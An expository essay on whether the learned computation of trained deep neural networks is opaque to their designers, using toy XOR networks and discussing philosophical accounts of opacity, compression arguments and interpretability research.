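# Whether the Inference Dynamics of Trained Deep Networks Are Inaccessible Even to Their Designers

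## What designers specify and what training adds

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. Image recognisers, Go-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots are all deep neural networks. Engineers write the structure of such a program, but not the rules by which it tells a cat from a dog. The structure has blanks where numbers should go, and an automatic procedure called training fills them in by adjusting the numbers over a large set of examples. What the finished program does depends on those numbers, which no person chose.

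Researchers disagree about whether the people who design a network can know how it arrives at its outputs. Some hold that the workings of a trained network are opaque even to its makers. Others think that everything in the network is visible, but that there is too much for a person to take in. A third group expects patient work to recover the workings piece by piece. All three groups start from the same facts about what a designer writes and what training produces.

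### A forward pass with nine numbers

A network is built from units. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more number, the bias (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). It then applies a simple fixed function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. The result is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets both the weights and the biases, and the word "weights" usually covers both.

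Units stand in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The architecture is the fixed layout: how many layers there are, how large each is, how they connect and which operations they apply. One run of an input through all the layers to an output is a forward pass. At each layer i the computer does the same two things:

z[i] = W[i] a[i−1] + b[i]

a[i] = g(z[i])

Here a[i−1] is the list of activations from the previous layer (or the input, for the first layer), W[i] is the table of weights, b[i] is the list of biases, and g is the fixed function. The activations of the last layer are the output.

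A very small network shows the whole process. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, then two "hidden" ReLU units between input and output, and one output that adds up what it receives. Each hidden unit has two weights and a bias, and so does the output, which makes nine numbers. Let them be such that

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the sum at h1 is 1 − 0 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. The sum at h2 is 0 − 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 1 + 0 = 1. If both inputs are 1, both sums are 0 and so is the output. Over the four possible inputs, the network outputs 1 exactly when the inputs differ, so it computes the logical function "exclusive or" (XOR).

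Changing four of the nine numbers makes the network compute AND. If h1 has weights 1 and 1 and bias −1, then h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). If both weights into h2 are 0, then h2 is always 0 and y = h1. The output is therefore 1 only when both inputs are 1.

| x1, x2 | XOR weights: h1, h2 | XOR weights: y | AND weights: h1, h2 | AND weights: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
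| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |

The architecture is the same in both cases but the function differs, so someone who knew only the layout could not tell which of the two functions the network computes. The layout still limits what a network can compute. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the simplest kind, with no hidden layer, cannot compute XOR whatever its weights, because no straight line separates the inputs that should give 1 from those that should give 0.

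Jurafsky and Martin also build XOR from two hidden ReLU units and an output, but with different weights from the network in the table: h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 − 2h2. Here h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 comes on only when both are, and the output subtracts 2h2 to cancel h1 in that case. For the input 1, 1 the hidden activations are 2 and 1, while those of the network in the table are 0 and 0. Both networks compute XOR correctly on all four inputs. So a person could know the architecture and every output and still not know the steps by which the network gets there.

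### What the designer writes and what the learning rule changes

In the example, a person picked the nine numbers by hand, which nobody does for a network of useful size. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, write that the code defining an object-recognition network takes less than 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. The code contains the architecture, the objective (a formula that scores how far the outputs fall from the desired ones), and the learning rule (a recipe for changing each weight based on that score). *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*, a review of image-recognition networks as models of biological vision, lists these three as the components that designers specify. *Beyond the reducing valve*, a paper on computational models of altered states of consciousness, adds the training data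 as a fourth, though designers select the data but do not create it. Lillicrap and Kording remark that one could read out every image and label to another person, who would still not grasp the whole.

A designer's specification can be short even for a very large model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models, gives the layout of the larger one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in a paragraph or so. The model has 61 layers, and each passes a list of 7,168 numbers to the next. Most of the units are in blocks called experts. Each layer has one expert that is always used and 384 others, six of which are used for any given token (a word or piece of a word). This layout has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are used for each token.

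The nine-number network is the easiest place to see how the blanks get their values. Suppose it has its XOR weights and the designer now wants it to compute AND. Let the objective be half the squared difference between the output and the right answer. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes it as changing each weight in proportion to the rate at which the error falls as that weight changes. Let the constant of proportionality be 0.1. On the input 1, 0 the network gives 1, but AND requires 0. Gradient descent therefore changes four numbers. The weight from x1 to h1 and the output's weight on h1 each drop from 1 to 0.9, and the biases of h1 and the output each drop from 0 to −0.1. The other five stay the same because x2 and h2 were both 0 on this input and contributed nothing to the error. The same input now produces 0.62 instead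 of 1.

Training repeats this step an enormous number of times with different examples. The designer wrote the rule and could in principle check any single step by hand, but never decided that a weight should be 0.9. A successful run need not end at the AND weights in the table, since other settings work as well. *MLDS* (2021), a collection of thousands of trained networks assembled for studying weights, reports that two networks with the same training procedure, the same data and similar test performance may have vastly different weights. The chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* in Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) presents this division of labour as an advantage, because the designer has only to find the right general family of functions and training finds the particular function within it.

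### Inference dynamics and the learned computation

After training, the weights normally stay the same for every input, while the activations vary. The inference dynamics of a trained network are the sequence of activations by which it turns an input into an output. One can write out the XOR network's dynamics for the input 1, 0 in full: the hidden activations are 1 and 0, and then the output is 1.

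A single forward pass of a language model ordinarily yields only one token of text. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores to probabilities that add up to 1. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the highest of six scores is 3.2 and becomes a probability of 0.74. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the longer text through the network again. If a model writes out a thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers, that ordinarily takes about a thousand forward passes. The inference dynamics then consist of the activations in all of these passes, and the visible text shows only the token picked after each one.

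People who ask how a network works usually want to know its learned computation, meaning the procedure that the trained weights carry out, described at a level above single multiplications. For XOR, that description might be "each hidden unit checks for one input without the other, and the output combines the two checks". A list of activations is a complete record of what happened, but it doesn't give this description. Lillicrap and Kording discuss an intermediate language for meaningfully describing trained networks, which in 2019 they did not think anyone had.

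Researchers who look for such descriptions often use three terms. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In the XOR network, the unit h1 represents the feature "x1 is on and x2 is off". In large networks, a feature often corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many units rather than the activity of a single unit. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. In the AND network, the path from the two inputs through h1 to the output is a circuit for the entire task, and h2 lies outside it.

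Such claims need to be tested, and the most common test is ablation, which means removing a component's activation, or replacing it with another value, and seeing how the output changes. Holding h2 at 0 in the XOR network makes the output wrong for the input 0, 1 but leaves the other three outputs correct, which fits the idea that h2 handles that one case. Holding h2 at 0 in the AND network doesn't change the output for any input.

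### Four meanings of "inaccessible"

People who call the inside of a network inaccessible may mean different things. The simplest complaint is that they cannot observe its weights and activations. OpenAI, for instance, has not disclosed the number of weights, the architectural details or the full training data of its language model GPT-5, so *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), which tested the model from outside, could describe it only from public documentation. This commercial secrecy does not affect the designers, who have every weight on file and can record any activation.

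A person may also be able to observe each value but not survey them all. *MLDS*, which considers networks of at most hundreds of millions of weights, says it is difficult to impossible for a person to validate a model by looking at its weights alone. Reading the 49 billion weights that DeepSeek-V4-Pro applies to one token would take a person about 1,550 years at one weight per second.

A network's values may be hard to interpret even when there are few enough for a person to read. Jurafsky and Martin's XOR network consists of nine numbers: 1, 1, 0 for one hidden unit, 1, 1, −1 for the other and 1, −2, 0 for the output. Few people would see at a glance what these numbers compute, though they could work it out in a minute with pencil and paper. Real networks take far more work, and their size is hard to separate from the difficulty of interpreting them. Lillicrap and Kording write that they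 can point to the weights and elementary operations but cannot otherwise say how a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog.

In its strongest sense, "inaccessible" means that nobody could understand the network even in principle, with any amount of time and any tools. Lillicrap and Kording mention this as a possibility and suggest that researchers might look for a proof of it. They also allow that the limitation might be human, and that a more capable intelligence could understand the network. Evidence that a network is inaccessible in one sense is not necessarily evidence that it is inaccessible in another. For example, no one can read 49 billion numbers, but there may still be a much shorter description of what they do.

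Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, defines two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque when human experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives the output y for the input x. It is training-opaque when they cannot, on inspection, say how in general its training data led to its weights. He illustrates the distinction with two ways a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis, by pointing to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour or by saying that the symptoms match those of earlier patients who had the disease.

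A network can be inference-opaque without being training-opaque, and vice versa. Søgaard, who attributes inference-opacity to the large number of weights, imagines a trained network and an exact duplicate whose weights were drawn at random and happened to match. The duplicate has no training history to explain, but explaining why it gives y for x is exactly as hard as it is for the original. Conversely, a network with only two weights can be training-opaque, because their final values may depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived, and engineers often keep no record of that order.

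Whether inference dynamics are inaccessible to designers is a question about inference-opacity, so a perfect record of the training run would not by itself answer it. The phrase "in general" in Søgaard's definition means that explaining one output for one input is not enough. The phrase "on inspection" plainly covers looking at the weights and activations, but it is unclear whether it also covers months of ablation experiments with specialised software. If it does not, a network could meet the definition of inference-opacity even though its designers, after enough work, understood it rather well.

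## The case that the learned computation is opaque to its designers

The people who build a network can print out its code and record any activation, and many of them still say that they do not know how it works. Their position comes down to a short argument:

1. The designers of a network specify its architecture, its objective, its learning rule and the data it trains on.
2. These specifications do not tell them which procedure the trained weights will carry out.
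3. Nobody wrote that procedure, so there is no document to read about it and no author to ask.
4. Therefore the designers know, from testing, that the network works, but they do not know how.

The two XOR networks work by different steps, and a designer who supplied all four right answers could end up with either. Anyone who also had the random starting weights and the order of the examples could calculate the final weights, but only by repeating the training run, and the result would be a list of weights the designers already had.

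Ordinary software differs from a trained network because a person programmed its behaviour. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of a video-game character who speaks a line of dialogue because a human programmed it in. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude language models, says that when a generative model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it picks certain words over others. A programmer who inherits badly documented code can look for the person who wrote it, or at least assume that person had a plan, but nobody planned the trained weights in that way.

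### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers took much of their vocabulary for this problem from work on computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being he or she is. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans. He says the computations in most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

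Whether a computation is opaque depends partly on which of its elements are relevant, and Humphreys says that this varies with the kind of process. In a mathematical proof, one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If the relevant elements of a forward pass are its activations, designers can look up any of them, and the only obstacle is their number. But if the relevant elements are the steps of the learned computation, designers may not know any of them. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and asks how anyone would recognise the turbulence or the temperature in the mountain of tape it produced. Designers who have a complete record of activations face the same difficulty in recognising the steps of the computation.

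Humphreys defines opacity as a relation between a process and a person at a time. Other writers are less clear about this. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that "opacity" can mean either a property of an AI system or the epistemic situation of the humans who deal with it. If opacity is a relation to a person, a network can stop being opaque to someone who learns more about it, even if its weights don't change. Humphreys accepts a similar consequence for simulations, saying that their opacity would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now solve only by brute computation.

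A trained network is hard for a person to follow, even though its individual operations are simple. Burrell (2016), quoted in Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), attributes this to a mismatch between mathematical optimisation in many dimensions and the way humans reason and give meaning to things. Training adjusts the weights only to reduce the error, and nothing in the procedure favours steps that a person would find natural. A symptom of this is adversarial examples, in which a change to a picture that is too small for people to notice can make a network misidentify it completely.

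Creel gives the example of diagnostic networks that weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors from a patient's records and return an answer such as "flu". These networks contain no reasons in a form that a doctor would recognise, so doctors often distrust them. A program called LIME supplies a rationale afterwards. It queries the network on cases close to the patient's and fits a simple linear model to the answers, which indicates the factors that count most in such cases. The linear model may well help the doctor, but it describes only the network's outputs near one case, and many different internal computations could produce those outputs.

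Creel divides transparency into three forms, each of which a system can have without the others. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program follows, stated as high-level rules. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data, which engineers need when, for example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope.

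A patient person could predict how a smallish network will classify a new image by tracing the response of every unit. In that sense, Creel says, it is possible to know how the code produces the result. But that person might not know why the network classified the image successfully, or how much each unit contributed. Creel concludes that people understand the learning algorithm but not the learned one, so neural networks lack functional transparency. This states the conclusion of the numbered argument more exactly. She considers it premature to give up, though, and wants researchers to work out which form of transparency they need for a given task and pursue that one.

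Philosophers of science also distinguish how-opacity from what-opacity. A network is how-opaque if people do not know how it changes in response to its training data. It is what-opaque if they do not know what it learned, meaning which patterns in the data its success depends on. Philosophers often take examples from particle physics, where the problem is urgent. According to Creel, the sorting procedures at the Large Hadron Collider keep only 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second, and some physicists dislike the idea of leaving that choice to a network whose selections they cannot explain.

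Baldi and colleagues (2014) trained deep networks to pick out signs of new particles in simulated collisions. They supplied raw quantities, such as a particle's momentum, either alone or with more informative quantities that physicists calculate from them, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. Other learning methods did much better with the calculated quantities, but the deep network did almost as well without them, so the researchers inferred that it had discovered the same information by itself. Chang and colleagues (2018) later found a way to check such inferences. They reweighted the data so that a chosen quantity no longer carried any information and measured how far performance fell. For one hypothetical particle, removing the mass information left the network unable to tell signal from background. For another, the network kept some of this ability until they also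 removed information about the angles at which particles emerged.

Deep networks differ from simulations in their what-opacity. People who write a simulation start with a model of the thing they are simulating, so the reasons for its output lie in equations they chose, while people who train a deep network start with data and have to find out afterwards which patterns mattered. Some philosophers hold that what-opacity is peculiar to deep learning, but this is doubtful, since researchers commonly call other learning methods inference-opaque too, including stacked ensembles, in which one model combines the outputs of several others. Chang's experiment reduced what-opacity without anyone reading a weight, but it worked because physicists already had names for the quantities they removed. They would not know what to remove if a network picked up on something no physicist had thought of.

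### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording give a reason to expect that designers who search for a network's learned computation will fail: there may be no description of it short enough for a person to grasp. In their view, understanding requires compactness, at least so far. Neuroscientists had already raised the underlying puzzle. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the dynamics of every neuron, the learning rule and the whole training history, and treats what it would mean to understand them as an open question.

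They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules cannot lose. Nobody knows a comparable set of rules for Go. People have long tried to distil the game into instructional books and have mostly failed, because any small set of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well has to encode much of that information, so a simplified version of it tends to play badly.

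Recognising objects is like Go in this respect, because the world is full of particular facts that do not follow from any principle. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that red ones appear in a famous song. People have to learn each of these facts separately, and they know roughly 30,000 categories of objects. A network that matched them would have to store a similar amount of detail. Most of the information in a working network therefore comes from the world, which Lillicrap and Kording say is arguably not compressible.

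Lillicrap and Kording's main evidence about actual networks concerns ImageNet, a benchmark in which programs classify photographs. They report that networks trained on ImageNet cannot readily be shrunk below about 100,000 free parameters while keeping most of their accuracy, even with methods such as distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. They point to one possible exception.

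This figure is limited evidence, because it shows how far engineers had compressed networks by 2019, not that a smaller network could not do the job. More importantly, 100,000 numbers are few enough that a person reading one per second could finish in about 28 hours, but that person would presumably still not understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording say that the compressed networks are not understandable to humans in any meaningful sense, and that even networks for reading handwritten digits are hard to convert into a readable form. If they are right, length is only part of the difficulty, since even a small network can be unintelligible.

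Lillicrap and Kording also consider whether a network might have a middle level of description, as a gas does. Nobody can list the state of every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure are enough for many predictions. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison holds for brains performing complicated tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry effects of experience since birth. The units of a trained network differ from one another in much the same way.

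So they recommend looking for understanding in the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. These fit into a few equations, and someone who knows them can build a new system, change it and predict some of the effects. Without them, a trained network would be of little use beyond the one task it already performs. This is good advice for an engineer who wants to build the next network, but it doesn't help explain what the present one is doing, because many different learned computations are compatible with the same architecture, objective and learning rule.

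In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar argument against trying to reverse-engineer networks component by component. They compare a large model to the weather. Meteorologists do not predict storms by tracking molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to expect that anyone will explain a model by tracking neurons. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, or about a paragraph, so the explanation would have to be a billion times shorter than the model. If such a short explanation existed, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. They cite deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem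 would have been solved ages ago.

Proponents of this view expect a compressed explanation of a network to keep the general pattern and lose the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. For example, an account of a driving system could be accurate for almost every street but not for the streets where the system crashes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite past interpretability research. In 2023, after months of intensive work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, DeepMind researchers found a group of components that seemed to handle a particular task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those components accounted for less of the model's performance. In 2021, other researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron of the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they switched to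 another collection of text. In March 2025, DeepMind researchers announced they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking activations down into features, after disappointing results. On one test, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, the technique had done worse than a simple baseline.

These are fair examples of failure, but Hendrycks and Hiscott do not conclude that the inside of a model is out of reach. They favour representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change, for instance, how honest a model is. Anyone who can do that has some knowledge of what the network represents. They also mention that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone deletes entire layers, and they take this to show that we can learn little from individual parts. It might equally show that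 the weights are quite redundant, in which case their size in terabytes overstates how much there is to explain.

### What developers say about their own systems

Developers often endorse the opaque view, at least as a description of the present. Amodei wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that outsiders are right to worry about this. He repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that these systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei compares training to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will go but not its exact shape. Developers likewise set the general conditions of training, and the mechanisms emerge from them.

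In September 2026, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*, their column for the news site Axios, that every leading AI laboratory had a team trying to work out what its own models were doing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told them that AI developers are much less able to design specific behaviours than traditional programmers are, and he too spoke of growing a system. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment (how well a model keeps to the goals its developers intend), wrote that auditing models for alignment was becoming really hard and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

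The column also quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, saying that no one fully understands the consequences of AI becoming extremely capable. His remark is about AI's effects on the world and would still be true if OpenAI could explain every weight in its models, so it is not evidence about the learned computation.

Amodei's statement is much more relevant, and he is well placed to make it because his staff have full access to the weights. But he also has a stake in the subject, since his essay asks companies and governments to put more effort into interpretability, which Anthropic hopes to turn into a commercial advantage. He does not claim that the ignorance is complete or permanent. He reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more. He also says he would bet strongly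 on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in advanced models within five to ten years, which he would not do if he believed the learned computation was inaccessible.

### From "nobody wrote it" to "nobody can find it"

The numbered argument shows that designers do not automatically know how a trained network computes. Someone who writes a sorting program knows how it sorts because he or she chose the method, but someone who trains a network does not choose the method it learns. Calling the learned computation "inaccessible" is a stronger claim, and nothing in the four steps supports it. Physiologists discovered how blood circulates even though nobody designed the circulation. Similarly, if gradient descent had produced the XOR network, a person could still work out by hand what its nine numbers do.

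A program can be opaque even when people wrote every line of it. Creel describes climate models that teams have assembled over many years from separate models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation. The programmers keep adding kludges, which are local fixes that make the program run but have no theoretical basis. The result can be a program whose algorithm nobody knows. Lacking an author also does not make something permanently opaque.

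A defender of the opaque view has to add a premise to reach the stronger conclusion, and there are two main candidates. The first is that every description of the learned computation that is accurate enough to count is too long for a person to understand. The second is that the steps of the computation do not correspond to any concepts that people have or could acquire.

Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example is the best support for the compression premise, but it shows only that a network's *knowledge* is hard to compress. An encyclopaedia is also hard to compress, but a child can learn to use one in a few minutes because the entries are in alphabetical order and each describes the thing it is named after. A network might likewise consist of a fairly simple procedure and an enormous stock of facts that the procedure uses. People could then understand the procedure and look up the facts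 as needed. Whether real networks separate the two in this way is an empirical question, and they may not, since the same weights could serve both purposes.

A large network can still have a short description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* includes a simulated network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers are enough to describe its state at any moment. That network is linear, however, whereas deep networks contain nonlinear functions such as ReLUs. There is also some evidence that training can simplify what a deep network computes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses grokking, in which a network that has seemingly only memorised its training examples abruptly begins to handle new ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity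 typically fall at that point, as if a general method had replaced a long list of cases. The simpler computation may still be far too complicated for a person to understand.

Much of the disagreement about compression is about what an explanation has to do. Lillicrap and Kording set a very high standard. They say a useful intermediate language would let engineers write a powerful image-recognition network directly in code, with no training at all. Such a description would have to contain everything the network has learned, which is why nobody can fit it into a paragraph. But people rarely need that much. Someone who wants to know whether a diagnostic network relies on the patient's age needs only a correct answer to that question. Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about rare cases still applies to anyone who wants a guarantee about everything a model might do, since a partial description can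 leave out the case that matters.

The premise about meaning is harder to assess. Burrell's mismatch makes it plausible that many steps inside a network have no name in any human language, and Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that the existence of human-graspable steps is an assumption. But people may later find names for these steps. Physicists had no concept of magnetic lines of force until Faraday introduced one, and it then took about two decades to develop fully. The lack of clear meaning in single neurons is also weak evidence that a network has no meaningful parts, because its features may be spread over many neurons in overlapping patterns, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. A defender of the premise must show that people could not form the concepts they need even with good tools and plenty of time. The fact that nobody wrote the procedure cannot show this, though perhaps mathematical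 results about hard problems, or about processes that have no shortcut, could.

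## The case that it is open to inspection but too large to grasp

Søgaard agrees that experts cannot say why, in general, a large network gives the outputs it does, but he thinks its computation is open to inspection. Every multiplication and addition in a forward pass is explicit, and a designer could in theory print them all out, but the printout would be too long to grasp. At 500 numbers a page, the weights that DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for a single token would fill 98 million pages. He concludes that what happens inside a network is accessible but too complex. This conclusion depends on his claim that networks are opaque because of their size, whereas other writers have attributed the opacity to other properties.

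### Five possible sources of opacity

Søgaard considers five properties that nearly all deep networks share:

- Size: they have very many weights.
- Continuity: they work with values that vary smoothly, not just with yes and no.
- Nonlinearity: they contain functions such as ReLU, so the output is not simply a weighted sum of the inputs.
- Instrumentality: their hidden units do not stand for anything that a person defined in advance.
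- Incrementality: they learn from small batches of examples that arrive in a particular order.

He tests whether a property is sufficient for opacity by adding it to a model that people find easy to understand and checking whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network might not make the network transparent if opacity has several sources, just as shortening the sentences of a difficult book does not make it easy if the topic is difficult too.

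He uses two kinds of simple model, decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers. A decision tree is a set of nested if–else questions. One of his trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders, which is XOR again, with "red" and "box" as the inputs. A Naive Bayes classifier estimates from its training data how common each attribute is in each class, then combines these probabilities as if the attributes were independent.

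| Property | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the examples makes no difference to the final model |

A decision tree can clearly be too large to grasp, because nobody could follow a million nested questions. This is less obvious for naive Bayes, since each attribute counts separately and a person could go through them one by one. Søgaard responds with the example of film reviews. If a 50-word review has four positive words and two negative ones, a person can say that the four outweigh the two. A 100-word review might have eight and four. As reviews get longer, the relevant words become too many to keep in mind, and often no shorter list would be enough. But size does not make these models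 training-opaque, because each of their parameters is a simple statistic that a person can calculate from the data.

Continuity is not sufficient because a small Naive Bayes classifier already works with continuous probabilities, and people find it easy to understand. Small decision trees show the same for nonlinearity. ReLU itself resembles a simple tax system, in which people pay nothing below a threshold and a fixed share of what they earn above it. To show that two nonlinear steps in a row are still manageable, Søgaard gives this example:

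f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise x

g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise x

Neither step changes an input of 10, so the result is 10. The first step leaves an input of 20 unchanged, but the second turns it into 83 because it is above 15. An input of 40 becomes 124 and then 499. The result is x for inputs up to 15, 4x + 3 for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and 12x + 19 for anything higher. (Unlike a real ReLU, these functions jump at their thresholds, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) A longer sequence would be harder to trace, which he attributes to its length.

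Søgaard disputes the view, held by some philosophers, that networks are opaque because hidden units have no inherent meaning. He compares hidden units to the compound quantities that scientists routinely use, such as momentum (mass times velocity) and mass (volume times density). A small decision tree that uses an object's mass does not become harder to understand just because mass combines two other measurements. He adds that people usually consider clustering methods transparent, although these sort data into groups that may not match any category in the world.

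Incrementality does not affect inference-opacity, as Søgaard's example of the randomly drawn duplicate network showed. It does affect training-opacity, because the final weights can depend on the order of the examples, whereas Naive Bayes arrives at the same statistics in any order. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which discusses AI in mathematics, describes the training of networks as transparent, but it means the general procedure, which students often program in a first course. Søgaard asks why one particular run ended with the weights it did. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026), which cites him, still finds no thorough analysis of the sources of training-opacity, and argues that complexity may be a major contributor.

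### Whether size is enough

Networks have all these properties at once, and properties that are harmless separately might be harmful together, which a test that adds one property at a time cannot detect. Søgaard replies that some networks lack one or more of the properties, and that other learning methods are also large, instrumental and incremental without being notorious for opacity. His example is online random forests, collections of decision trees that update as data arrive. He also says he has found no small model in the literature that is inference-opaque.

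The random forests are an awkward example for him, because by his own account a large enough forest should be opaque. Networks without nonlinear functions are awkward too, because multiplying their tables of weights together gives a single table with exactly the same outputs, however many layers they have. If such a network has two inputs and one output, a million weights reduce to three numbers. ReLUs generally prevent this, because each may be on or off for a given input. Twenty ReLUs have up to about a million combinations of on and off, each with its own linear formula. So a reader may be able to grasp a small nonlinear model or a large linear one, but not a model that is both large and nonlinear.

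The film-review example raises a similar doubt. "The positive words outweigh the negative ones" is a good general explanation of the classifier's verdict on a review of any length, even if nobody can remember all the words. Søgaard defines inference-opacity in terms of why the model gives its outputs in general, so a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters may not be opaque. Opacity seems to depend on the length of the shortest adequate explanation, which need not grow with the number of weights. In a footnote, Søgaard grants that some architectures may need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand, but he still attributes the opacity of each to its size.

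He proposes, as a bold empirical hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offers a way to test this. ARC trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters on algorithmic tasks and released them as hard cases for anyone who hopes to understand networks completely. A person could read all the parameters of the largest in under 24 minutes. According to 4o4-ai's summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC does not think the field is close to fully understanding the whole set.

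ARC's standard for "fully understand" is demanding, and experts might be able to explain in general why one of these networks gives its outputs without meeting it. Still, the networks are a problem for the hypothesis unless "small" means a few dozen parameters, and Søgaard doesn't give a cutoff. If "small" just means "small enough for a person to understand", the hypothesis is true by definition.

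### Following every step without understanding

Søgaard argues that people cannot wrap their heads around a large network "in a reasonable amount of time", a phrase borrowed from the philosopher Claus Beisbart. *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart 2021) uses the phrase more narrowly, to talk about checking a computation by hand. The proof of the four-colour theorem, for example, needed a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations, which no person could do by hand in a reasonable time. Some philosophers have likewise defined the opacity of computer simulations as the impossibility of checking them by hand.

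Beisbart thinks this leaves out understanding. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation. She knows that a certain variable was above 1 at one step and above 0.8 at the step before. But she may not grasp that the earlier value is part of the reason for the later one, and she may be unable to say what would have happened if the earlier value had been different. Beisbart defines a method as opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

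Nothing is too large for Susan to grasp, so if she still does not understand, size cannot be the only obstacle. A defender of Søgaard could answer that a network's weights specify exactly how each activation depends on earlier ones, so Susan could work out the connections. She could work out how the numbers are connected, but people usually want an explanation in other terms. Beisbart gives the example of a British climate model that predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. One could explain this outcome through the computer's hardware, its computations, or the modelled atmosphere and oceans. He thinks only the last kind of explanation is realistically within human reach, and the designers of a network have no equivalent of the modelled atmosphere and oceans to use in explaining it.

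It is easier to test what would have happened under different conditions in a network than in a climate simulation. To find out how a different treatment of clouds would affect the sea level, climate scientists have to run the simulation again, and even a low-resolution version of this model needs about four hours of processor time per simulated month on one type of chip. Network designers can usually change an activation and repeat a forward pass very quickly. Beisbart doubts that rerunning a program amounts to understanding it, but leaves open whether a person and a computer working together should count as a single investigator.

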